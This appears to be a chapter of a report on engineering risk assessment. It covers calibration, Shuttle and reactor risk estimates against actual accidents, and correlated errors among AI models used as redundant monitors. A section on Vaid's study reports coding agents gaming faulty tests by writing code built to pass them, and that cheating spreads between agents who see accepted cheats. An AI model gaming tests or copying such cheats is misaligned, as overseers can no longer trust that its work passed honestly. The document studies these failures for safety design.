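Tversky and Kahneman found a similar contrast between two ways of asking for a range. One group chose values that they thought had 9-to-1 odds of being above or below the truth, and they were overconfident. A second group, who were shown those values and asked for the odds, gave a median of only 3 to 1 and were underconfident. Tversky and Kahneman thought a suitable combination of the two methods might give well-calibrated ranges, but they didn't test one. To use both methods, an expert could first name a failure rate that the component is 90 per cent likely to stay below, and later judge how likely it is to stay below a rate that someone else has chosen.

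Training has had modest effects. In one series of experiments, people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. Without training, they gave odds above 50 to 1 for more than half of their answers. People who had heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration gave odds of 50 to 1 or higher for about a third of their answers, but only 83 per cent of those answers were correct, and such odds are justified only if at least 98 per cent are. These experiments tested overconfidence in general, so a lecture on missing branches might work better or worse.

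When risk builds up over many demands, stating the total may help. Slovic and colleagues give the example of seat belts. A fatal accident occurs about once in 3.5 million car trips, which sounds negligible. Over 50 years and about 40,000 trips, the chance of dying in one is about 1 per cent, and the chance of at least one disabling injury is about 33 per cent. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figures viewed seat belts more favourably than people who considered a single trip, though the study didn't track their later behaviour. Similarly, an engineer could present the ten-function system's risk, at one demand an hour, as a 20 per cent chance of at least one undetected failure in a year.

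## How past risk assessments compare with what happened

The best evidence about professional risk analysts, whom the fault-tree experiments did not test, comes from comparing their assessments with the accidents that followed. Researchers have done this mostly for spaceflight and nuclear power, two fields that have both numerical risk estimates and a few disasters.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA lost two Space Shuttles with their crews: Challenger in 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, and Columbia in 2003. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300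 years and expect to lose only one.

Two of the Shuttle's 135 flights ended in the loss of the vehicle. The chance of at least two losses was 39 per cent under the engineers' estimate and about one in a million under the managers'. The record therefore rules out the managers' figure and is consistent with the engineers' as an average over the whole programme.

It was probably too low for the early flights, however. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's PRA from the end of the programme, which included the lessons of 30 years of flights and both accidents, to recalculate the risk at important points in the Shuttle's history. The recalculated risk for the first flight was 1 in 12. A newspaper report reproduced in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) gives the risk as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next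 16.

Several teams had already tried to estimate the same risk. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, from NASA's safety office and two consultancies, collect the results in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

| Assessment | Basis | Chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Wiggins, 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
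| Weatherwax, 1983 | More use of failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| NASA, 1995 | PRA of limited scope | 1 in 131 |
| NASA, 1998 | Similar, but without integrating the parts | 1 in 234 |
| NASA, 2003 to 2010 | Full PRA | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Hamlin, 2011 | Full PRA applied to the first flight | 1 in 12 |

The first two teams assessed the same vehicle a year apart, and their estimates differ by a factor of at least 29. The 1995 assessment covered ascent, landing, propulsion and only three of the orbiter's systems, so its figure may be low partly because it left things out.

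Hamlin's figure also comes from a model. If the risk was 1 in 10 on every early flight, NASA had an 8 per cent chance of completing the 24 flights before the Challenger accident without a loss, which is low but doesn't rule the figure out. Analysts who know how two Shuttles were lost may also overestimate how likely those two causes were.

### Listed failures with the wrong probability

Benjamin and colleagues removed the hindsight from Hamlin's model to find out how much of the early risk an analyst could have calculated in advance. The Shuttle accidents had two causes, a catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor and debris striking the vehicle during ascent. The researchers kept the design of the first Shuttle but gave these two causes the much lower probabilities that applied at the end of the programme. This reduced the calculated risk on the first flight from 1 in 12 to about 1 in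 42. Just before the Challenger accident, the risk calculated with hindsight was about five times the risk calculated without it.

These figures allow a rough breakdown of the managers' error. The risk before Challenger was 1 in 10, and a detailed assessment at the time would have put it at about 1 in 50. The managers' figure was 2,000 times lower than that, so most of their error came from dismissing risks that an ordinary assessment would have counted. The remaining factor of five came from risks that the assessment would have missed or underrated. This breakdown assumes that analysts in the 1980s would have estimated the other failure probabilities correctly. That assumption is generous, although Weatherwax did reach 1 in 35 in 1983.

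Failures that nobody had listed account for hardly any of that factor of five. Benjamin and colleagues class both accidents as underappreciated risks rather than unknown ones. Engineers knew before Challenger that the rubber O-rings sealing the rocket motor's joints could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that foam from the external tank could damage the orbiter. According to the paper, they underestimated both dangers because earlier flights had succeeded and because nobody had properly checked the models. For example, nobody had validated the model of foam damage over the full range of flight conditions. The Shuttle's programme manager told the newspaper that there was "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. That may be true of the exact number, but it is hard to reconcile with what engineers knew about the O-rings and the foam.

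In a fault tree, these would have been basic events with probabilities that were too low. Listing more causes was the remedy that worked best in the fault-tree experiments, but it would not have corrected those probabilities.

Hamlin found that successful flights did little to reduce the space shuttle's risk, which barely changed over the first 25 flights and then fell in steps when NASA redesigned something after a serious event. The changes after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 per cent. It later rose by about 80 per cent when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, which unexpectedly caused more debris strikes. An assessment completed before that change would have been out of date even if no one had altered the orbiter.

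The model also included software. Orr (2015), who documented errors in the Shuttle's flight software, cites a NASA estimate of a 1 in 600 chance of a software error destroying the vehicle during the first ascent and leaving the crew unable to eject. That is about 2 per cent of the total risk for that flight. Neither the first flight nor all 135 Shuttle flights together could show whether the estimate was right.

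Jones (2021), in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, traces the managers' optimism to the Moon programme of the 1960s. NASA then put Apollo's chance of success at less than 5 per cent. The agency's head feared that such numbers would do irreparable harm and stopped numerical risk assessment. Apollo's success seemed to vindicate the decision, and NASA designed the Shuttle without a way for the crew to escape during launch. Jones regards the decision to stop numerical risk assessment as the root cause of the Shuttle accidents. This account of the design choices is plausible, but one agency's history is not enough to establish that better numbers would have changed them.

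### Adding a margin for what the assessment misses

Benjamin and colleagues propose keeping a reserve for risk, much as engineers routinely hold back part of a budget for unexpected costs and spacecraft designers hold back part of the mass allowance. They reason that a calculated probability covers only the known risks, so comparing it directly with a safety limit assumes that all other risks are negligible.

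Across 19 families of rockets launched between 1957 and 1999, 28 per cent of the first five launches failed, compared with 7 per cent of all launches. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that probabilistic risk assessments tend to miss these early failures because they typically describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flight experience have removed many of the faults. They therefore estimate the risk of a new rocket's early flights from the flight records of older rockets.

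The ratio of total to known risk at the start of a programme varied widely.

| Vehicle | Circumstances | Total risk divided by known risk |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz | Extreme time pressure | About 10 |
| Shuttle | New design, schedule pressure | About 5 |
| Atlas | Moderately strong time pressure | About 3 |
| Delta | Based on an earlier rocket, with its unreliable parts replaced | About 1 |

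For each vehicle, the total risk halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed each problem that appeared.

The proposed margin is a multiple, m, of the known risk:

total risk = known risk × (1 + m).

Benjamin and colleagues suggest an m of about 1 for a new system built without much time pressure or new technology, by an organisation that puts safety ahead of cost. They suggest about 4 for a system with new technology, schedule pressure and a hierarchical management, and as much as 9 in extreme cases. Once a system has been through at least 125 uses and its failure rate has levelled off, m falls to 0. If the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 1,000 and m is 4, the calculated risk must be below 1 in 5,000.

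There is little evidence for particular values of m. Most of the rockets never had a PRA, so the authors inferred known risk from how failure rates fell over time, and they acknowledge that other methods give different initial rates. They cite Delta in support of a margin of 1, although their own ratio for Delta implies a margin close to 0. The safest conclusion is that the actual risk of new systems has often been several times their known risk, and that haste and novelty increase the difference.

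A margin also can't correct a bad assessment. Multiplying the Shuttle managers' figure by five gives 1 in 20,000, which is still too low by a factor of 2,000. Benjamin and colleagues therefore restrict their values to systems with a full-scope PRA whose results agree with experience from similar systems, which would exclude an AI component with no comparable predecessor.

### Counting reactor accidents

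Nuclear power has a longer record, which analysts measure in reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). They usually count core damage, meaning serious damage to the fuel. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

By the end of 2012, the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents in that time, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. Unlike the Shuttle accidents, two of the three fell partly outside what analysts had modelled. At Three Mile Island, inadequate control-room instruments kept operators from diagnosing the problem, a possibility the 1975 study had not included. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses of the period did not cover.

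The 1975 study covered American reactors, so the comparison is weaker evidence against it than it appears. The United States had one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the true rate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident in that time was 17 per cent.

*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) compares the accident rates that manufacturers calculate for new reactors with the historical record. Areva calculated 7 core-damage accidents per 10 million reactor-years for its EPR design, and Westinghouse 5 per 10 million for its AP1000. Raju counts eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years. His count includes three at Fukushima, where three reactors melted down, and adds two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany to the better-known accidents.

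He then asks how probable it is that the true rate is as low as a manufacturer's figure, λ. He starts by treating all rates as equally likely and updates on n accidents in T reactor-years. When λT is small, the answer is approximately

(λT)ⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)!

The manufacturer's rate for the EPR implies 0.011 accidents (λT) over the whole world record. With n equal to 8, the probability is about 5 × 10⁻²⁴. Counting Fukushima as one accident raises it to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. If Raju also assumes that safety improved steadily, by up to a factor of 50 since the first commercial reactors, the probability is still only about 1 in 100 billion.

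These tiny numbers depend on Raju's assumption, which the manufacturers would reject, that safety has improved by a factor of at most 50. The accidents all happened at older designs, and Areva's figure implies that the EPR is more than 700 times as safe as the average reactor in Raju's record. His cap nearly excludes that possibility before he looks at the data. His calculation shows that past reactors were not as safe as the EPR is supposed to be, which is not in dispute, but it can't settle how safe the EPR is.

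The manufacturers' figures have very little operating evidence behind them either. By the 3/n rule, confirming Areva's figure would take more than 4 million reactor-years without an accident. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) found that the rate of publicly known incidents and accidents of all sizes fell by a factor of 2.5, from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. Minor incidents may not follow the same trend as meltdowns, and a new design can improve more than an existing fleet, but a 700-fold improvement would be far larger than the one recorded over those 47 years.

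Raju also asks why manufacturers resist liability for accidents in India if they trust their own figures. At an accident rate of 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, insuring a reactor up to the legal cap of 25 billion rupees would cost about 2,500 rupees a year. The companies' resistance is consistent with doubts about the calculated rates, but they might have other reasons, such as the fear, which Raju mentions, that a future government would lift the cap.

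### Disputes over the count

Rose and Sweeting count only four core melts in power reactors up to the end of 2011. They leave out experimental and military reactors and treat the three meltdowns at Fukushima as one accident, because the same earthquake and tsunami struck all three reactors.

| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Raju | 8 | 1,900 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one | 6 | 2,500 |
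| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 3,700 |
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | 5,000 |

Rose and Sweeting also estimate how much chance could have affected their result. The chance of seeing four or more accidents would have been 2.5 per cent if the expected number had been 1.09, and the chance of seeing four or fewer would have been the same if it had been 10.24. These values give a 95 per cent interval of one accident per 13,548 reactor-years to one per 1,442. For the 443 reactors in operation, that means 0.8 to 7.7 core melts in the next 25 years, with a central estimate of 3.

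Counting Fukushima as three meltdowns, as Raju does, is right for estimating how often a given reactor melts down, since each reactor contributes its own operating years. But his formula treats the accidents as independent, and the three meltdowns had a common cause. Rose and Sweeting's choice to count Fukushima as one accident is therefore better for calculating the statistical interval.

The comparison also depends on how core damage is defined. Siu and colleagues list published counts ranging from 3 to 11 accidents, and note that assessments have used different endpoints. Some define core damage as the water level falling to the top of the fuel, others as much of the fuel melting. At Three Mile Island, the fuel began to melt about 40 minutes after the water fell to the top of it. Comparing a calculated rate of core damage with a count of meltdowns therefore means comparing slightly different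 events, which makes the assessment look better than it should.

Their main objection is still that such counts ignore differences between plants and changes over time. Calculated risks for American plants alone differ by more than a factor of ten, depending on factors such as the number of backup generators and the local earthquake hazard. This is a fair objection to using a world average for a particular plant. But if the industry could answer every accident by saying that the plants have since changed, no accident would count as evidence against an assessment.

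For American nuclear plants, the calculated and observed accident rates do not clearly conflict. Recent assessments give an average of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The single accident at Three Mile Island gives about 1 in 3,000, but with a 90 per cent interval from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250. One accident is too little evidence to tell whether the assessments are right or several times too low.

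### Learning from near misses

Near misses are more common than accidents, so they provide more data. After the 1975 study, a review group recommended that the NRC analyse events that could have led to core damage, and in 1979 the agency set up a programme to do so. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes the method. The law requires plants to report failures of safety functions and departures from their licence conditions. Analysts search these reports for precursors, events that form part of a possible path to core damage, and place each one in an event tree. They take the failures that occurred as given and calculate the probability that the remaining protections would also have failed.

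The simplest way to estimate an accident rate from near misses is to add up their chances of ending in core damage and divide by the operating time. If a fleet had five near misses in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 50 chance of ending in core damage, together they would count as 0.1 accidents. The estimated rate would be 0.1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

For 1969 to 1979, analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports and found 169 precursors, or near misses. They estimated the rate of severe core damage at 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor-year, 46 times the figure in the Reactor Safety Study. For 1980 and 1981, the estimated rate dropped to 1.6 in 10,000, but they found about as many precursors per year, so counting precursors alone would not have shown the improvement. The analysts attributed the drop to more reliable systems, extra protection and less linkage between the failures in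 each event.

Later figures are harder to compare. The number of precursors with at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage fell from 33 in 1987 to 5 in 1997, but Sattison warns against reading a trend into the reports because the selection rules and models kept changing. Some events also did not fit the models. In 1990, analysts evaluated 28 precursors and set aside 53 other potentially significant events as impractical to analyse or too poorly documented.

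A precursor estimate is only partly independent of the assessment it might be used to check. The near miss happened, but the chance that it would have become an accident comes from an event tree. If the tree assumes that two backups fail independently when they don't, the precursor estimate will be too low for the same reason as the original assessment.

Near misses can still correct an assessment by revealing causes of failure. Maggio, Groen and colleagues point out in *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process* that risk models often rely on historical or generic failure statistics, whereas anomalies in a system show which failure mechanisms are present in it. The foam strikes on shuttle orbiters before the loss of Columbia were such anomalies.

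### Fire assessments that may be too pessimistic

Assessments can also overstate risk. Many engineers in the nuclear industry think they do so for fire, which accounted for about 70 per cent of core-damage risk in a group of assessments for 20 American reactors. No fire has ever caused core damage at a power reactor, so Siu, Coyne and colleagues at the NRC compared the assessments with precursors instead. They found in *Fire PRA Maturity and Realism* that the result depended on a single event, a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. An earlier analyst had given that fire a 20 per cent chance of leading to core damage, and other estimates ranged from 3 to 40 per cent.

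The precursors imply a somewhat higher average fire risk than the assessments do if Browns Ferry is included, and a much lower one if it is excluded. The NRC staff thought that excluding it was probably closer to the truth, since plants had greatly improved their fire protection since 1975, but they were uneasy about discarding data because a problem had been fixed. They concluded that the evidence mildly supports the view that fire assessments overstate the risk, but that the size of the overstatement can't be determined.

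They found firmer evidence in the intermediate steps. Fires that force a reactor to shut down are common enough to count.

| Event caused by fire | Rate in three fire models, per reactor-year | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor shuts down | About 0.1 | About 0.03 |
| Plant loses outside power | About 0.01 | About 0.002 |

The models overestimated these events by factors of roughly three and five. The final figure for core damage is not necessarily wrong by the same amount, because analysts spend less effort on scenarios that contribute little to it. The assessments also left out some features of real fires, such as several fires at once or an explosion that does more damage than the flames.

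### What a record of rare events can test

A very low estimate can quickly prove wrong. Raju describes how Boeing estimated, when it sought certification for its 787 airliner, that the lithium-ion batteries would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. This happened twice in the first 52,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

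Critics tend to pick out the estimates that failed, which can make risk assessments look worse than they are. An airliner has many parts, each with its own estimate. If 1,000 correct estimates each allow a 1 in 1,000 chance of early failure, on average one part will fail early, and that failure will attract all the attention. The battery estimate fails even after allowing for this, because a chance of 1 in 74,000 is much smaller than 1 in 1,000. A fairer test of a method would add up the failures predicted by all its estimates and compare the total with the number that occurred.

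Confirming a low estimate takes far longer than refuting one. A fleet of 100 American reactors would have to run for 600 years without core damage to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Raju makes the same point about India, where officials had cited the country's clean record as proof of safety. India had accumulated 394 reactor-years of operation. Even if its reactors suffered core damage once in 1,000 reactor-years on average, they would have had a 67 per cent chance of avoiding it over that period.

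An assessment can also change the outcome it predicts. If engineers read that a mission has a 5 per cent chance of success and then fix the worst problems, the mission may succeed even though the estimate was right when they read it. Apollo's success is therefore weak evidence that its estimated chance of success was too low.

The parts of an assessment are easier to check than its final result. Siu and colleagues report that component failure rates in American nuclear probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) broadly agree with operating data, as do the calculated reliabilities of four of five types of safety system. There was too little data to judge the fifth. Expert guesses in early PRAs about how often disturbances start turned out to be too high. But checking the parts can't reveal a missing scenario. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study gave fire only cursory treatment, and the Browns Ferry fire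 prompted analysts to develop detailed models. Analysts also paid little attention to the risk from shut-down reactors until a French study around 1990 found that it could be comparable to the risk at full power.

The ten-function system could produce useful evidence much sooner than a nuclear plant. At one demand an hour, at least one function should fail on about 87 demands a year, enough to check that part of the calculation within months. Errors that both monitors miss should be rarer, about 1 in five years if the monitors are independent and about 5 if their beta factor is 0.2. These errors trigger no alarm, so the utility would have to find them by comparing the system's outputs with what later happened on the grid.

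## Tests of whether AI systems fail together

A utility would need years of its own records to learn whether its two monitors miss the same errors. Experiments can give a rougher answer sooner. The best-known experiment, from the 1980s, tested programs written by people. Since 2025, several research groups have run similar tests on AI models.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1980s, the case for majority voting among separately written programs depended on the assumption that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. All 27 then ran on the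 same million random inputs, and any output that differed from that of a trusted reference program counted as a failure.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, six program versions never failed, and the average version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The gap is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

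Their published counts also give a rough beta factor. When one version failed, a given other version failed on the same input about 2 per cent of the time, which would be low even for hardware. But each version failed so rarely on its own that the average pair still failed together 36 times as often as independence predicts.

The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent the voting method, and several of his former students objected that the students' programming process was careless, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that their own experiments had found hardly any identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had counted matching faults in the code without checking whether programs failed on the same inputs. Faults that looked unrelated, in separate parts of two programs,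 sometimes caused failures on the same input. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, whose team included one of the critics and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

The reply is convincing about independence, but it leaves open whether a stricter process would have reduced the dependence, which nobody had tested. Voting still helped in the experiment. The average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one version to 0.00004 for a vote of three, a factor of nearly 20. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have fallen by a factor of more than 600.

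### The same program, written by AI

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated the experiment in 2026 with the original specification. The researchers made 69 attempts, varying the coding tool, the model (such as GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6) and the programming language. Of these attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those programs then made no errors on a million inputs.

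Most of the coincident failures came from one geometrical mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger when the points lie nearly in a line. Programs written in different languages by different companies' models made this mistake.

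The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. A vote of three programs fails on all 419 if at least two of them are among those 18, and hardly ever fails otherwise. Voting therefore cut the average number of failures per million inputs only from 387 to 131, a factor of three. The totals also imply that when one program fails, any given other program fails too about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the students' programs. Most of the 15 per cent comes from one mistake, so a different specification could easily have produced a much higher or lower figure.

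### Agreement on wrong answers

Other studies test models that answer questions directly. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of multiple-choice results, one with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the other with 71 models and about 14,000. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. In the 71-model collection, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice among the wrong options. In the 349-model collection, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected from random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. Many of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so they are well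 behind current ones.

Kim and colleagues' measure isn't a beta factor, because it covers only the questions both models get wrong and doesn't show how common those questions are. If two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, independence predicts that both will be wrong on 10. If they are both wrong on 10 and choose the same wrong option on 6, they score 60 per cent. Two models that are both wrong on 80 and choose the same wrong option on 48 also score 60 per cent, even though they share most of their errors.

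The measure is more useful for a design that compares two models' outputs and raises an alarm when they differ, because two identical wrong answers raise no alarm. Kim and colleagues also had one model judge other models' answers. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A monitor that checks a dispatch recommendation by working out its own answer could make the same mistake.

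*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Scores ranged from 58 per cent for an old model to 90.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 per cent, worse than the best model alone. Weak models alone don't explain this, because if models with these scores had made independent errors, their vote would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. On questions that some models got wrong, an average of 87 per cent of the failing models chose the same wrong option.

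A vote succeeds only if most of its members are right, but the two monitors in the ten-function system fail only if both miss an error. The comparable figure is the share of questions that all 15 models got wrong, which was 5 of 305, or 1.6 per cent. If the models failed independently, the share would be about one in 3 billion. But the five questions are suspect. One asked about a legal document that the researchers hadn't supplied, and they judged another ambiguous. A bad question makes every model fail at once, so a test with even a few will overstate how often the models share a weakness.

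In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three work like a single noisy forecaster. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the outcome is the same for every model. If two people independently picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1 on questions where half the answers are yes, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. All three models did overestimate the chance of a yes on average, which is a shared bias, but the 0.77 can't show how much else they share.

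### Copies of one model

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for a utility that runs both monitors on one model. It uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. Each simulated player followed one of two conventions for interpreting hints. Five language models from 2025 and 2026 had to work out every player's convention from the opening rounds of 250 games. Each model answered four times per game so that the researchers could treat the answers as coming from separate copies.

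Three copies of a Claude model were all wrong about a player 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. For three copies of GPT-5.4-mini, the ratio was 3.5. Some of the excess came from players who had received no hint, for whom the copies usually picked the convention listed first in the prompt. The table excludes those players.

| Team of three | Error rate of one | All three wrong | If independent | Effective number |
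|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |
| Different Claude models | 17% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.48 |

The last column gives the number of independent observers, each with the same error rate, that would all be wrong equally often. The formula is

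effective number = ln P(all wrong) / ln P(one wrong).

Three copies of Opus 5.5 are equivalent to 1.11 independent observers. If three monitors each missed 5 per cent of errors and were also equivalent to 1.11 independent ones, they would all miss an error with probability 0.05^1.11, or 3.6 per cent. Three fully independent monitors would all miss about 1 in 8,000 errors.

Better models made fewer errors, but every copy made a larger share of those errors. When one copy of GPT-5.4-mini misread a player, the other three did so too 41 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Opus 5.5. Letting Opus 5.5 reason longer, with 13 times as much text per answer, left the effective number almost unchanged at 1.10. The team of different Claude models failed together less often than the Opus team, even though its members were less accurate on average.

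People share errors too. Beaumaster and Schrater found that three people labelling the same photograph were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Such ratios tend to grow as individual errors become rarer, so they are a poor way to compare groups with different error rates.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found a similar pattern in numerical estimates. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small open models to questions such as how many of some object exist, where a good answer is within a factor of about three. For a typical model, about 91 per cent of the variation in error came from the question and only 9 per cent from differences between repeated answers. They use a different formula for the effective number, which suits answers that a team averages:

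effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Here N is the number of answers and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from the question. With ρ at 0.906, thirty answers from copies of the same model are equivalent to 1.1 independent answers. Answers from thirty different models would be equivalent to about 1.65 independent answers. Averaging the answers from thirty copies reduced the typical error by only 1.7 per cent.

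Letting the copies discuss their answers made them agree more without making them much more accurate. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had shrunk by 93 per cent, but the copies' shared error had barely changed. Control-room operators who treat disagreement between copies as a warning sign would lose most of that signal if the copies could confer. Fortuna and Bertalanič didn't test frontier models or models with extended reasoning, but the Hanabi results suggest that newer models have the same problem.

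### Failures that spread between agents

Copies of an AI model can share an error without any contact, and AI agents that read one another's work can also pass errors on. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or break its instructions and cheat by writing code designed to pass that test.

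In one set of experiments, agents could see a record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it showed only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected reduced copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat.

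Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running gpt-5.6-luna, and planted one cheater in each. The agents worked in rounds, and each saw the previous code of six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had been accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. The share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 per cent.

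The effect varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. The networks stopped cheating completely on a second problem. All the tasks involved programming with a faulty test, and it remains unknown how readily an ordinary mistake, such as a bad demand forecast, would spread in the same way.

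In a fault tree, a shared cause, such as a storm or a flaw in a common model, makes components fail together without changing each one's failure rate, while a failure that spreads from one component to another raises the second component's failure rate. For example, suppose that an agent cheats on 4 per cent of problems when it sees honest work and on 94 per cent after it sees an accepted cheat. If a second such agent always reads the first agent's work, an accepted cheat by the first raises the second's chance of cheating from 4 to 94 per cent.

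| | Second agent cheats | At least one cheats | Both cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 7.8% | 0.16% |
| Shared cause, always together | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Second copies from first | 7.6% | 7.8% | 3.8% |

A shared cause raises the probability of failure at the AND gate but lowers it at the OR gate. Copying raises it almost as much at the AND gate without lowering it at the OR gate. Testing each agent alone would miss the effect, because both failure rates would come out at 4 per cent. Replacing one agent's model can remove a shared flaw, while cutting the link between the agents stops the copying. Vaid's reviewer result suggests that a monitor should also remove bad output from any log that other agents read, because labelling it as rejected may not be enough.

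### Error rates over repeated runs

The ten-function example assumes that each function fails on 1 demand in 1,000, but the models in these experiments failed much more often when they answered directly.

| Task | System | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Colombian law questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.5% |
| Hanabi conventions, after a hint | Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% |
| Faulty programming test, working alone | gpt-5.6-luna | 7% cheated |
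| Faulty programming test, cheat in view | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 84 cheated |
| Interceptor program, once written | 48 AI-written programs | 0.04% |

The first three rates are 70 to 110 times the assumed one. If each of the ten functions failed on 10 per cent of demands, at least one would fail on 65 per cent of demands. However, these rates probably overstate how often a model would fail at a routine task, because researchers choose questions difficult enough to distinguish between models. The perfect score in the fourth row is also limited evidence, because 84 runs without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 3.6 per cent under the 3/n rule.

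Only the AI-written programs had a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and they are also the only systems in the table that run without a model. About 30 per cent of the attempts to write one failed, but 200 tests were enough to filter those out. The remaining programs were fixed code that engineers could test like any other. A utility may get a much lower failure rate by having a model write a forecasting program, and then testing the program, than by asking the model for every forecast.

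Repeating the same test adds little evidence if a model tends to make the same error every time. Suppose engineers collect 1,000 clean runs by repeating each of 100 situations ten times. If 90 per cent of the variation comes from the situation, as in Fortuna and Bertalanič's numerical estimates, then under the averaging formula the ten runs of each situation are worth about 1.1 independent runs. The whole set counts as roughly 110 tests, which rule out a failure rate above about 2.7 per cent. Treating all 1,000 runs as independent would give a limit of 0.3 per cent.

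### From these tests to a control room

The experiments imply very different beta factors. The table applies each factor to the ten-function system, with monitors that each miss 5 per cent of errors. The figures for copies count only errors that all three other copies repeated.

| Source of the figure | Beta factor | Both monitors miss | Top event per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
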